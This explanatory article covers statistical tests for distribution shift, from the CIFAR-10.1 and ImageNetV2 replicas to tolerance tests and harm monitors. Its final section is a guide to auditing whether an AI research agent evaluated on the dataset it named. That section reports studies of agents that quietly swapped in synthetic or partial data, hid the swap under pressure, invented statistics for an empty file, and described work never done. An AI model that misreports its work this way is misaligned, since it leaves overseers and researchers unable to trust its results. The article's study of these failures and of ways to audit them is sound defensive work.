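5. They removed near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, and inspected the ten nearest neighbours of every new image.

They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished. Liu et al. and Wei et al. report 2,031 images in the version they tested, while Wang et al. list 2,021 for version 4. The difference is too small to affect the results below.

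### The fall in accuracy

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested more models on the new set and built a similar replica of ImageNet, called ImageNetV2. Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Fall in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
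| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since an accuracy of 90% measured on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of only 88.6% to 91.3%. The two main remaining explanations are that the models may have adapted to the particular images in the old test set, or that the new images may come from a slightly different distribution.

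Recht and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if adaptation were the cause, because they came after the longest period of tuning on the same images. Each extra point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 went with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1, and the order of the models hardly changed. This is good evidence against growing overfitting, although it can't rule out a fixed amount that all the models share.

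"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy on its new test sets to slightly harder images. On ImageNet, using only the easiest images from the candidate pool recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. The paper calls it "astonishingly hard" to replicate the distribution of either the CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet test set, even with the original instructions and source.

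### Bias from the replication procedure

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for part of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. To match the difficulty of the original images, the replicators paid workers to judge whether each image fitted its label, then chose new images whose approval rates matched those of the originals. But an approval rate from a handful of workers is noisy, and the noise doesn't cancel out when the two pools of images differ in quality.

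Suppose that ten workers judge each image, and that images come in two kinds, with true approval rates of 70% and 90%. The 90% kind is five times as common as the 70% kind in the original dataset, and this ratio is reversed in the pool of new candidates. Among images that exactly eight workers approved, the average true rate is 86% for the originals but 73% for the candidates, because most of the selected candidates are 70% images that scored above their true rate. The new images are therefore harder, even though both groups have the same observed approval rate.

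Engstrom and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for this bias, 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall on ImageNetV2 remain unexplained. That figure doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, because two authors selected its images by judgement and had no approval rates to match. Other biases could still have affected CIFAR-10.1, such as the first annotators taking the clearest pictures and leaving the harder ones behind. Recht and colleagues kept their sets small partly to limit this effect.

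### Telling the sets apart without labels

If the images are labelled, a fall in accuracy can reveal the difference between the two sets. VGG classifies 93.0% of one set correctly and 84.9% of the other, and a two-sided comparison of those proportions has 80% power with about 230 labelled images from each set. Liu and colleagues point out that such falls imply that the joint distribution of images and labels differs between the sets, provided the classifiers are independent of the old test set. They asked whether the images alone differ, which is a harder question.

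They trained each test on 1,000 images from each set and ran it on another 1,031 from each, with ten repetitions. All power figures in this section are at the 5% significance level.

| Test | Images per set (training + test) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with a deep kernel | 1,000 + 1,031 | 74% |
| Mean embedding test (compares the sets at a few learned points) | 1,000 + 1,031 | 59% |
| Classifier, average logits | 1,000 + 1,031 | 53% |
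| Classifier, accuracy | 1,000 + 1,031 | 45% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel of learned bandwidth | 1,000 + 1,031 | 32% |
| Smooth characteristic function test (compares them at a few learned frequencies) | 1,000 + 1,031 | 17% |

These tests can separate two sets that were built to be the same, but not reliably. Under Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, 45% power with 2,062 held-out images corresponds to a classifier that correctly identifies which set an image came from only about 51.7% of the time. At least one known difference could produce an effect of about that size. Step 1 left out the rarer keywords, which supply up to 5% of CIFAR-10, and a classifier that recognised all of those images could reach 52.5%.

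According to Liu and colleagues, Recht and colleagues had already tried what amounts to an accuracy-based classifier test, and it did not detect a shift. If the test's power was similar to the 45% above, this was weak evidence that the replication had succeeded.

### Later tests on the same pair

Wang and colleagues ran their two flow-based tests and six earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg need no training, so they used every image for testing.

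| Test | Images per set (training + test) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-based, trained by regression | 1,000 + 1,021 | 99.8% |
| Flow-based, trained for signal-to-noise ratio | 1,000 + 1,021 | 99.5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 0 + 2,021 | 94% |
| MMDAgg | 0 + 2,021 | 86% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 1,000 + 1,021 | 83% |
| AutoTST (automated model selection) | 1,000 + 1,021 | 78% |
| Classifier, average logits | 1,000 + 1,021 | 43% |
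| Classifier, accuracy | 1,000 + 1,021 | 40% |

All eight tests had measured false alarm rates between 4.6% and 6.3%, so extra false alarms don't explain the high power. AutoTST's lead over the two plain classifier tests again shows how much power depends on the choice of model. MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg don't learn any features of the images, so their results suggest that part of the difference between the datasets lies in fairly simple pixel statistics.

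Ranking a figure from this table against one from Liu and colleagues' table would be a mistake, because the deep kernel's score varies between experiments. With 1,000 training images per set and the same network design, it scored 74% in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 83% in Wang and colleagues'. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, two nearly identical versions of it scored 61% and 67%, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points. A new test that scored 80% could therefore look better or worse than the deep kernel, depending on which of these figures it was compared with.

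Each trial also reuses the same 2,000 or so CIFAR-10.1 images, changing only how they are divided and which CIFAR-10 images they are compared with, so a 99% rejection rate doesn't come from independent trials. If both sets came from the same distribution and were redrawn many times, the rejection rate would average 5%, but it could still reach nearly 100% by chance in up to one redraw in 20. The true chance is probably far smaller, but repeating the test on the same images can't establish that.

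English and colleagues did not evaluate their path-based test on CIFAR-10.1. In their image benchmarks, the difference between the datasets is concentrated in a tenth of the items, so good results there don't show that the test would detect a replica whose differences may be spread over all the classes.

### Using more images from the larger set

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000, so Wei and colleagues used the pair in December 2025 to measure how much their method for unequal samples helps. They trained deep kernels on 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images and between 1,000 and 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. One version then ran the test on equal samples, while the other kept the unequal ratio in both training and testing and used a training objective designed for it.

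The table is based on the assumption that each test used all 1,031 remaining CIFAR-10.1 images. The two test samples differ in size, so the last column gives the harmonic mean of their sizes. Wei and colleagues show that this mean replaces the ordinary sample size in the theory.

| CIFAR-10 images for training | Power, 1,031 test images per set | Power, unequal test samples | Unequal test samples (CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10) | Harmonic mean |
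|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 67% | 1,031 and 1,031 | 1,031 |
| 2,000 | 72% | 88% | 1,031 and 2,062 | 1,375 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 98% | 1,031 and 4,124 | 1,650 |
| 8,000 | 82% | 99.9% | 1,031 and 8,248 | 1,833 |

Both versions were trained on the same images, so the gap between them comes from the larger test sample and the new training target. The experiment changed these two together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Adding CIFAR-10 images would soon bring little further gain, because the size of the smaller set limits the harmonic mean to 2,062 however many are added.

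### A larger fall that is harder to see

ImageNetV2 lowered the accuracy of most good models by 11 to 14 points, more than CIFAR-10.1 did, yet it is much harder to detect from the images. Wang and colleagues compared it with the original ImageNet validation set, using 2,000 images from each, half of them for training. The deep kernel test had a power of 11%, and the two classifier tests had a power of 6%, barely above the false alarm rate. The better of the flow-based tests reached 64%.

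Network size doesn't seem to explain that lead. The flow-based network has fewer than 6,000 parameters and the deep kernel more than 700,000, but when Wang and colleagues gave the deep kernel an adapted version of the small network, its power fell to 7%, and the power of the classifier tests rose only to 10% and 13%. ImageNet is also harder for any test of this kind. It has 1,000 classes, so 1,000 training images contain about one example of each, and Wang and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

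Labels again make the task far easier. ResNet-152's accuracy falls from 78.3% to 67.0%, a drop that a tester could detect with 80% power from about 240 labelled images per set, almost the same number as for CIFAR-10.1.

### Official splits that fail the test

The official MNIST training and test sets, by contrast, differ in a way that is easy to detect but that Rabanser and colleagues judged harmless. Their KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels.

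They chose the digit 6 after looking at the most suspicious images, so a strict reader would also correct for the choice among ten digits. Multiplying the p-value by 7,840 (784 pixels times ten digits) gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still tiny. The difference itself is modest. MNIST has 5,918 6s in its training set and 958 in its test set, and if the test used them all, the p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 between the two cumulative curves for one pixel. With only 100 6s from each set, the test would need a gap of 0.32 to detect a difference, so it would probably have missed this one.

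The shift may arise because the two MNIST sets contain digits from different writers. The digits are clustered by writer, so the KS test, which treats them as independent, overstates the evidence. Many benchmarks deliberately separate their splits by writer, patient, hospital or date so that a model can't score well by recognising them, and this separation can cause the splits to fail a two-sample test.

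A test comparing MNIST's training images with its official test images may well reject the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution, even though both sets are genuine MNIST. A rejection is therefore evidence that one dataset was substituted for another only if the difference is larger than those between genuine samples of the same benchmark.

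## Setting the threshold, the sample size and the control runs

Before testing the real samples, a tester can run the same procedure on pairs of samples with no shift to count false alarms, and on pairs with a shift of known size to measure power.

### Control runs without a shift

Suppose a tester has 4,000 reference images and 1,000 comparison images. For a control run, the tester replaces the comparison images with 1,000 randomly drawn reference images and tests these against the other 3,000. Nothing has shifted between two random parts of one sample, so any alarm is false. If the true false alarm rate is 5%, 200 runs give ten alarms on average, and any count from about 4 to 16 is consistent with that rate. Each run has to repeat the whole pipeline, including compression and training, to reveal mistakes such as fitting PCA to only one of the samples.

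Random splits miss problems caused by collecting the two real samples differently. On the Trendyol table, Pullu and colleagues got KS alarms on every unaffected block because of the identifier columns. Random halves of the reference data would have had matching identifiers and raised few alarms. Where possible, the tester should therefore also compare genuine samples collected separately, such as data from two ordinary months.

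Control runs can also set the threshold. Suppose the tester has K values of the statistic from unshifted batches and reports a shift only when the new value exceeds them all. The false alarm rate is then at most 1/(K + 1), because under the null hypothesis each of the K + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. A 5% level therefore needs at least 19 control runs, and a 1% level needs at least 99. Pullu and colleagues set their threshold near the 99th percentile of 29 values. With 29 values, the lowest rate this argument can guarantee is 1/30, or 3.3%, and they acknowledge that their threshold doesn't guarantee a 1% rate.

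Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *When to Trust a PFN* for CALD, a monitor for models that classify the rows of a table. They prove that, with K control runs, a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of α gives a rate of at most α + 1/(K + 1). For a 5% level and 50 control runs, that limit is about 7%. The proof requires independent batches, all compared with the same fixed reference data. Repeated splits of one small sample overlap, so they meet this condition only roughly.

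### Injecting shifts of known size

To measure power, the tester alters one side of each control run and counts how often the test detects the change. The most useful alteration imitates the suspected problem, for example by replacing some items with items from another source.

The table shows what to expect from a simple test that compares the average of one score at the two-sided 5% level. The injected change raises each affected item's score by one standard deviation. The figures come from a normal approximation and assume independent items.

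| Share of items affected | 100 items per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 5% | 6% | 20% | 94% |
| 10% | 11% | 59% | over 99% |
| 20% | 28% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 1,000 items per sample, a result of "no shift" is good evidence against a change affecting a fifth of the items, but only weak evidence against one affecting a twentieth. To detect a change affecting a tenth of the items with 80% power, the tester needs about 1,600 items per sample. Halving the share of affected items roughly quadruples the sample size needed.

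For real pipelines, the tester has to run simulations with enough repeats and enough sizes of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used 200 repeats per setting, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. In Pullu and colleagues' study, the limit of detection could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the strong and weak settings. To locate it, they suggest a finer grid, from 0.5% to 10% of labels flipped in seven steps, with several random seeds for each.

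The injection also needs checking. Pullu and colleagues found that 148 of the 158 single-number columns in their table contained only zeros, including the user-action columns they would naturally have altered, so they built a label from columns that varied. They then checked that the share of flipped labels matched the design, that no label had changed before the planned start, and that the other columns had kept their averages and spreads.

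### Fixing the choices before seeing the comparison sample

The tester can try any number of tests and representations on control runs and injected shifts, because none of these use the comparison sample. Before opening that sample, the tester should write down the representation, test, significance level, sample sizes and any tolerance. Someone who runs ten independent detectors on the comparison sample and reports the one with the smallest p-value has a 40% chance of a false alarm at the 5% level. If the tester used control runs to choose the settings, the threshold should be set with fresh ones.

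Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much it can matter to choose a setting after seeing shifted data. In their main experiment, they chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset, using data that they knew had shifted. CALD then detected the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 at least 99% of the time with 128 images. In a separate analysis with one fixed learning rate, its average statistic was nearly the same for the two sets. They say their false alarm guarantee does not cover the tuned version, and report that a fixed rate gives similar detection on average over all the datasets.

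### Items that come in groups

Four images of one patient carry less information than images of four patients. If each group has m items and any two items in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent items. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the number of independent items that the sample is worth. The last column shows how often a test of averages at the 5% level raises a false alarm if the tester ignores the groups. The correlations are invented.

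| 1,000 items per sample | Correlation within a group | Worth in independent items | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file stored twice | 1 | 500 | 17% |
| Four images per patient | 0.5 | 400 | 22% |
| 20 passages per document | 0.2 | 208 | 37% |

An ordinary permutation test doesn't solve this problem. In the real comparison, all of a patient's images are in the same sample. Reshuffling single images spreads them over both samples, so the differences between patients largely cancel and the reshuffled gaps are too small. The test must therefore reshuffle whole patients, which limits how small the p-value can be. If each sample has two patients with four images each, there are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 images into two groups of eight, but only six ways to divide the four patients into two pairs, so the p-value can't be below 1/6.

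Roschewitz and colleagues did this when they reshuffled whole mammography exams. They also kept only one exam per patient, dropped exams without exactly four images, and sampled by exam.

Control runs have to split the data by group too. If both halves contain images of the same patients, the halves are too alike, and the false alarm rate looks correct even for a test that raises too many false alarms on new patients. Having several correlated images per patient also lowers power. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 59% in the power table falls to about 28% if the change affects a tenth of the patients.

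Groups can be nested within larger groups, such as patients within hospitals. If all the reference images come from one hospital and all the comparison images from another, no permutation test can distinguish a lasting shift from the ordinary differences between hospitals, because each side has only one hospital.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, a test detects differences too small to matter. If the average score differs by 0.02 standard deviations between two sources, even the best classifier based on that score would identify an item's source only 50.4% of the time. A test would usually miss this difference with 10,000 items per sample, but with 100,000 the typical p-value is below 0.00001.

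A p-value is also a poor measure of how large a shift is. Lu and colleagues simulated a small local difference and a large global one. A classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the first and 64.9% for the second. Yet the permutation test with the classifier gave a p-value of 0.012 for both differences, and the one with MMD gave 0.016 for both, because these were the smallest values possible with so few reshuffles.

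The tester should therefore report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. Lu and colleagues use a classifier to estimate a lower bound on the total variation distance. For road tests of the same self-driving system, this bound was about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions. They look for local differences only if the lower confidence limit of the classifier's accuracy is between 51% and 60%. They treat any shift as too small to locate if the limit is below that range, and as too widespread if it is above.

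#### Testing against a tolerance

Another remedy is to change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference no larger than ε", where ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. With a classifier, for example, the tester can check whether accuracy exceeds 52% rather than 50%. Rejecting the null hypothesis then takes 5,283 correct answers on 10,000 held-out items instead of 5,083, and a rejection is evidence that the total variation distance is more than 4 percentage points.

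Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, develop a kernel test of this kind, first released in 2025. For a kernel with a maximum similarity of 1, they measure distance as

squared MMD / (4 − average similarity within p − average similarity within q)

The denominator accounts for how the same MMD can be easier or harder to detect, depending on how concentrated the distributions are. In the paper's simulations with the squared MMD held at 0.005, p-values fell as the distributions became more concentrated. The new distance is larger for concentrated distributions, so it follows the p-values more closely than the MMD does.

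A permutation test can't provide the threshold here. Reshuffling assumes that items are interchangeable between the samples, but under the new null hypothesis p and q may differ. Zhou and colleagues instead use the fact that, for large samples of m items each, the estimate is approximately normal when the true distance is ε. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the estimate exceeds

ε + 1.645 × σ/√m

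where σ comes from the data. The method assumes independent items, so it doesn't yet cover grouped data.

Choosing ε is the hard part. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting it to the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For digit images, the distance between the official MNIST training and test sets would be a natural choice.

To show that the datasets are close, the tester needs a confidence interval for the distance between them whose upper limit is below ε. A non-significant test result isn't enough.

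### How far a score can move

Even a large shift can leave a score unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues give an exact formula for the fall in a model's accuracy. Let r be an item's probability density in the comparison distribution divided by its density in the reference distribution. If every kind of item in the comparison distribution also occurs in the reference distribution, then

fall in accuracy = average over reference items of (r − 1) × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right)

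A shift changes a model's accuracy only if it changes the share of items the model gets wrong. If a model is wrong on 10% of reference items and such items become twice as common, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A two-sample test may also detect a large shift when items the model gets right are replaced by others it gets right, although accuracy stays at 90%.

Accuracy can't change by more than the total variation distance, because accuracy is the probability of the set of items the model gets right, and the distance is the largest change in the probability of any set. *MMLA* (2026) proves more generally that an average loss between 0 and some maximum changes by at most that maximum times the distance. Nguyen and colleagues' bound is valid but twice as large. *MMLA*'s proof also covers comparisons between two options, such as two models. The difference between their average losses can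 change by up to twice as much as a single average loss can. If the distance is 4 percentage points, an accuracy lead of less than 8 points could reverse.

A trained classifier's accuracy does not put an upper limit on the score gap, because it gives only a lower bound on the distance. If the best possible classifier could identify an item's source only 52% of the time, the distance would be 4 points, and we would know without labels that the score gap was at most 4 points. But a trained classifier that is right 52% of the time may be far from the best possible one, so the distance could be larger. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes this point about software that tries to separate students' writing from AI text: a classifier's failure is not evidence that two sources are close unless the classifier is nearly optimal.

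The shortcut is misleading on CIFAR-10.1. Liu and colleagues' accuracy-based test had the power of a classifier that tells the two datasets apart with about 51.7% accuracy. Taken as an upper limit for any classifier, that figure would allow a model's accuracy to fall by at most 3.4 points, but the model with random features lost 12.5. Chance and adaptation to the old test set are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. A better classifier might separate the images more easily, or the relation between images and labels may differ between the datasets. A bound based on images alone applies to accuracy only if the labelling rule is the same in both.

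### Measuring harm with a few labels

Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the items that a classifier most confidently assigns to the comparison sample. If the task model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In one experiment, they divided photographs of objects by viewing angle. Their tests detected the shift, but the task model remained accurate, so they judged the shift harmless. They report that the method requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the items in the sample.

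The heuristic assumes that someone can label the items correctly and that the harm shows up in the items the classifier picks. Those items are also unrepresentative of the whole sample. A model might fail on all 50 of the most unusual images in a sample of 10,000, but those failures would lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. A random sample of labelled items gives a better estimate of the score, though the unusual items help to explain a change in it.

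A model's guessed labels can make an estimate from a small random sample more precise. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the remaining items and then correct for its mistakes. Suppose the error rate on 10,000 unlabelled items is 12% according to the guessed labels. On 200 labelled items, it is 11% according to the guessed labels but 15% according to the true ones. The guesses understate the error rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. The correction works however poor the guesses are, although poor guesses make the estimate noisier. It requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution.

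### Measuring harm without labels

Methods that use no new labels have to make more assumptions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method that trains a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that the method's guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the deployed model is calibrated.

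CALD briefly retrains a model's output layers to stay correct on labelled reference items while contradicting the model's earlier predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict on familiar data, which keeps the error on the reference items high. They conflict less on unfamiliar data, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with TabPFN and TabICL, and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows the average alarm rates for batches of 128 items over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

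| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Test on the model's class probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance of these four, but it still raises an alarm on more than two in five harmless shifts, and it benefited from having its learning rate tuned on shifted data. Its theory covers only extreme shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure label shift and concept shift. According to the formula for the fall in accuracy, the fall depends on where the model is wrong. A detector can't determine this without labels, so no label-free detector can be perfect.

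Lu and colleagues estimate the new score by giving more weight to the kinds of reference items that have become more common. In a simulation where the true value in the comparison distribution was 0.410, the unweighted reference data gave 0.347 and reweighting gave 0.392. The method requires reference items of every kind that occurs in the comparison sample, and items with the same representation must have the same expected score in the reference and comparison distributions.

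A tester can also recreate the shift in labelled data and measure its effect on the model directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same change in the data can come from a new population or from a fault in the software that prepares the features. These causes can affect a model differently, so the tester has to know which to recreate. In the paper's experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of the model's performance.

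### Repeated checks and several detectors

A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weekly results are independent. They usually aren't, because each week's data are compared with the same reference sample, and an unrepresentative sample can cause alarms week after week. The Bonferroni correction is valid even when the results are dependent. For 52 planned checks, it lowers the level of each to 0.096%, and a permutation test needs at least 1,039 reshuffles to produce a p-value that low. If the number of checks isn't fixed in advance, a sequential test such as the betting method for classifiers is more suitable.

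Zhang and colleagues' monitor controls false alarms over any number of checks and tests only for harmful shift. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a set tolerance. It needs some labelled items in every round and a loss between 0 and 1. Because it averages over all rounds, a long period of low error can mask a recent rise. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 90 rounds and 25% for the next ten, the running average is only 7%, which would not trigger an alarm with a tolerance of 5 points.

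Running several detectors on the same data also requires a joint correction. For a classifier with ten classes, Roschewitz and colleagues' combined detector would produce 11 p-values, one from MMD and ten from KS tests. Splitting the 5% equally would leave only 0.45% for each test, including MMD. Bonferroni also allows unequal shares if the tester fixes them beforehand, such as 2.5% for MMD and 0.25% for each KS test. Alternatively, the tester can use control runs to set a threshold for the smallest p-value, which is less strict than Bonferroni when the detectors tend to raise false alarms together.

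## Checking whether an agent evaluated on the set it reports

AI research agents often run experiments and write up the results with nobody watching. An auditor may then want to know whether the reported score came from the evaluation set named in the write-up. A shift test sometimes helps, but simpler checks often settle the question first.

### Documented substitutions

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the invented task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They supplied the data, including 10,000 test items, and a script to load it. They had secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70% on them. In 7 of 40 runs, the system used only part of the supplied data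 or generated its own.

| System | Run | Best score expected on the supplied labels | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 11 | 70% | 66.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 16 | 70% | 71.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 80% | 80.3% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 7 and 8 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 11 | 70% | 97.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 13 | 70% | 100% |

Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change, and some of the AI Scientist papers didn't either. Scores of 97.5% and 100% are clearly too high for the supplied labels. The 66.0% score doesn't look suspicious, although it came from synthetic data. The reason given in the system's logs for using synthetic data was to train or prototype faster.

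Luo and colleagues also built an automated auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It judged 51% of cases correctly from the papers alone, about the 50% expected from guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Those figures cover four other faults, such as leaking test data into training, so they don't measure how well the auditor detects a substituted dataset. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

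Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, studied what agents do when the data are missing. They gave seven models three tasks whose data file was empty or far too small, with three attempts at each. Four of the models were Chinese (Kimi 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 Pro and Qwen3.5 397B) and three were American (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop or report failure. Under that prompt, the agents finished the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and hid this in 13. Without it, they used synthetic data in 35 of 63 runs and hid it in 2. Pressure to finish therefore mainly affected whether they admitted the substitution. (Yang and colleagues write that every model made up data in all three tasks, which their own count of 36 in 63 contradicts.)

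In one run, Claude received a file with nine column headings and no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature statistics, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

Newer agents still misreport their work, although the latest results don't measure dataset substitution separately. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each on open scientific problems. An automated judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had never done, didn't match the code or contradicted the recorded numbers. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, passed on none. Lee and colleagues also saw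 agents narrow the task without being asked, which could include evaluating on fewer items.

The judge was itself GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Claude passed 12 of them and the original judge passed 6, but both ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first.

They also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 reported results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric, run or dataset. An auditor learns little from finding the reported score somewhere in the logs, since that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in their samples.

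*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, for substitutions, where the report names a dataset but the code generates synthetic data or uses a small subset. It found none in 96 repositories, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. It excluded another 79 because the data or the trained model was unavailable, so substitutions there cannot be ruled out.

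### Choosing a check

The best check depends on what the auditor holds.

| The auditor holds | Check to run | Evidence behind the check |
|---|---|---|
| The files the agent used | Compare hashes, then individual items | Exact comparison, with no statistics |
| Resized, reformatted or otherwise reprocessed items | Match near-duplicates, then run shift tests | Researchers have tested shift detectors on simulated shifts and benchmark replicas, not on agents' substitutions |
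| Only logged predictions | Rerun the model on the claimed set and compare outputs | Inference from how classifiers behave |
| Only a score | Compare it with a rerun, and check that the score is possible | Researchers have tested both ideas on related problems |

No published study appears to have tested this sequence of checks as a whole, so its detection and false-positive rates on real agents are unknown. The order of the checks and the worked examples below are inferences from general results.

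### With the files, compare hashes first

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length code. Identical files always give the same code, and different files practically never do. The auditor downloads the claimed set from its publisher, hashes it and compares the result with the hash of the agent's file. A match shows within seconds that the two files are the same, which no shift test can show, however high its p-value.

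A mismatch between file hashes proves only that the files differ by at least one byte. Sorting the rows, changing the line endings or using different compression changes the hash even when the items are the same. After a mismatch, the auditor compares individual items. Row numbers and file names are quick to compare but can mislead, since an agent may renumber rows after filtering or reuse a file name for new content. It is safer to decode each image to pixels, or strip stray spaces from each text, and hash the result with its label. The label matters because the same images with different labels make a different evaluation set.

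Suppose the agent's file has 2,000 items. Of these, 1,940 match the claimed set on both content and label, 20 match on content only, and 40 match nothing. The auditor can inspect the 60 exceptions directly, without computing a p-value.

Hashing can detect a wrong evaluation set that a shift test would miss. The two halves of a randomly split benchmark have the same distribution, so if an agent evaluates on the wrong half, a shift test raises an alarm only at its false alarm rate. Comparing hashes shows that the two halves have no items in common. Hashing is also far more sensitive to small substitutions. If an agent has replaced 5% of the items, an auditor who looks up the hashes of 59 randomly chosen items has a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement. In the earlier power table, a shift test on 1,000 items per sample detected a change to 5% of the items only 20% of the time.

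#### Was the subset random?

Even after the hashes match, the auditor may still need to test whether the agent picked its items at random. Suppose that all 2,000 items belong to the claimed set of 10,000 and the agent says it picked them at random. The auditor should compare them with the 8,000 items the agent left out. Comparing them with all 10,000 would put the same items in both samples, and the usual two-sample tests assume that the samples don't overlap.

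Row numbers may show directly which items the agent used. If they run from 1 to 2,000, the agent took the top of the file, and if the file is sorted by class, those rows could cover only two of ten classes. Otherwise, class counts are a good place to start. With ten equally common classes, a random 2,000 items would include about 200 from each, with a standard deviation of 12, so a class with only 150 items is more than four standard deviations below the expected count.

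### With reprocessed items, look for near-duplicates

Exact hashes won't match the claimed set if the agent saved only resized images or reformatted text. If the processing code is available, the auditor can run it on the claimed set and hash the results. Otherwise, the auditor needs a comparison that tolerates small changes.

For images, one common method is a perceptual hash. Software shrinks each image to a tiny grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour, producing a string of, for example, 64 bits. Resizing or recompressing an image changes few of those bits. The auditor pairs each used image with the claimed image whose bits differ least, and accepts the pair if the number of differing bits is below a threshold. For text, the auditor can instead compare passages by the share of five-word sequences they have in common.

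The threshold matters because the auditor compares so many pairs. If the bits of unrelated images were independent coin tosses, about one pair in 100 million would differ in 10 bits or fewer. Comparing 10,000 images with 10,000 others makes 100 million pairs, so we would expect about one false match. Real photographs produce more, because many have a bright sky above dark ground. To set the threshold, the auditor can resize and recompress some of the claimed images and count how many bits change, then check how few bits separate different images in the claimed set.

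If nearly every item the agent used matches a distinct item in the claimed set, the auditor has identified the set, and a shift test would only measure the effect of the processing. Shift tests become useful when matching is impossible, for example because the agent kept only 32 compressed features per image. The auditor then compresses the claimed set in the same way and compares the two sets of features.

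Even official splits of one benchmark can fail the test, so a rejection is weak evidence of a swap unless the difference exceeds what control runs on genuine samples produce. A non-significant result is also weak evidence that no swap occurred, since several tests often missed the difference between CIFAR-10 and its replica.

### With logged predictions, rerun the model

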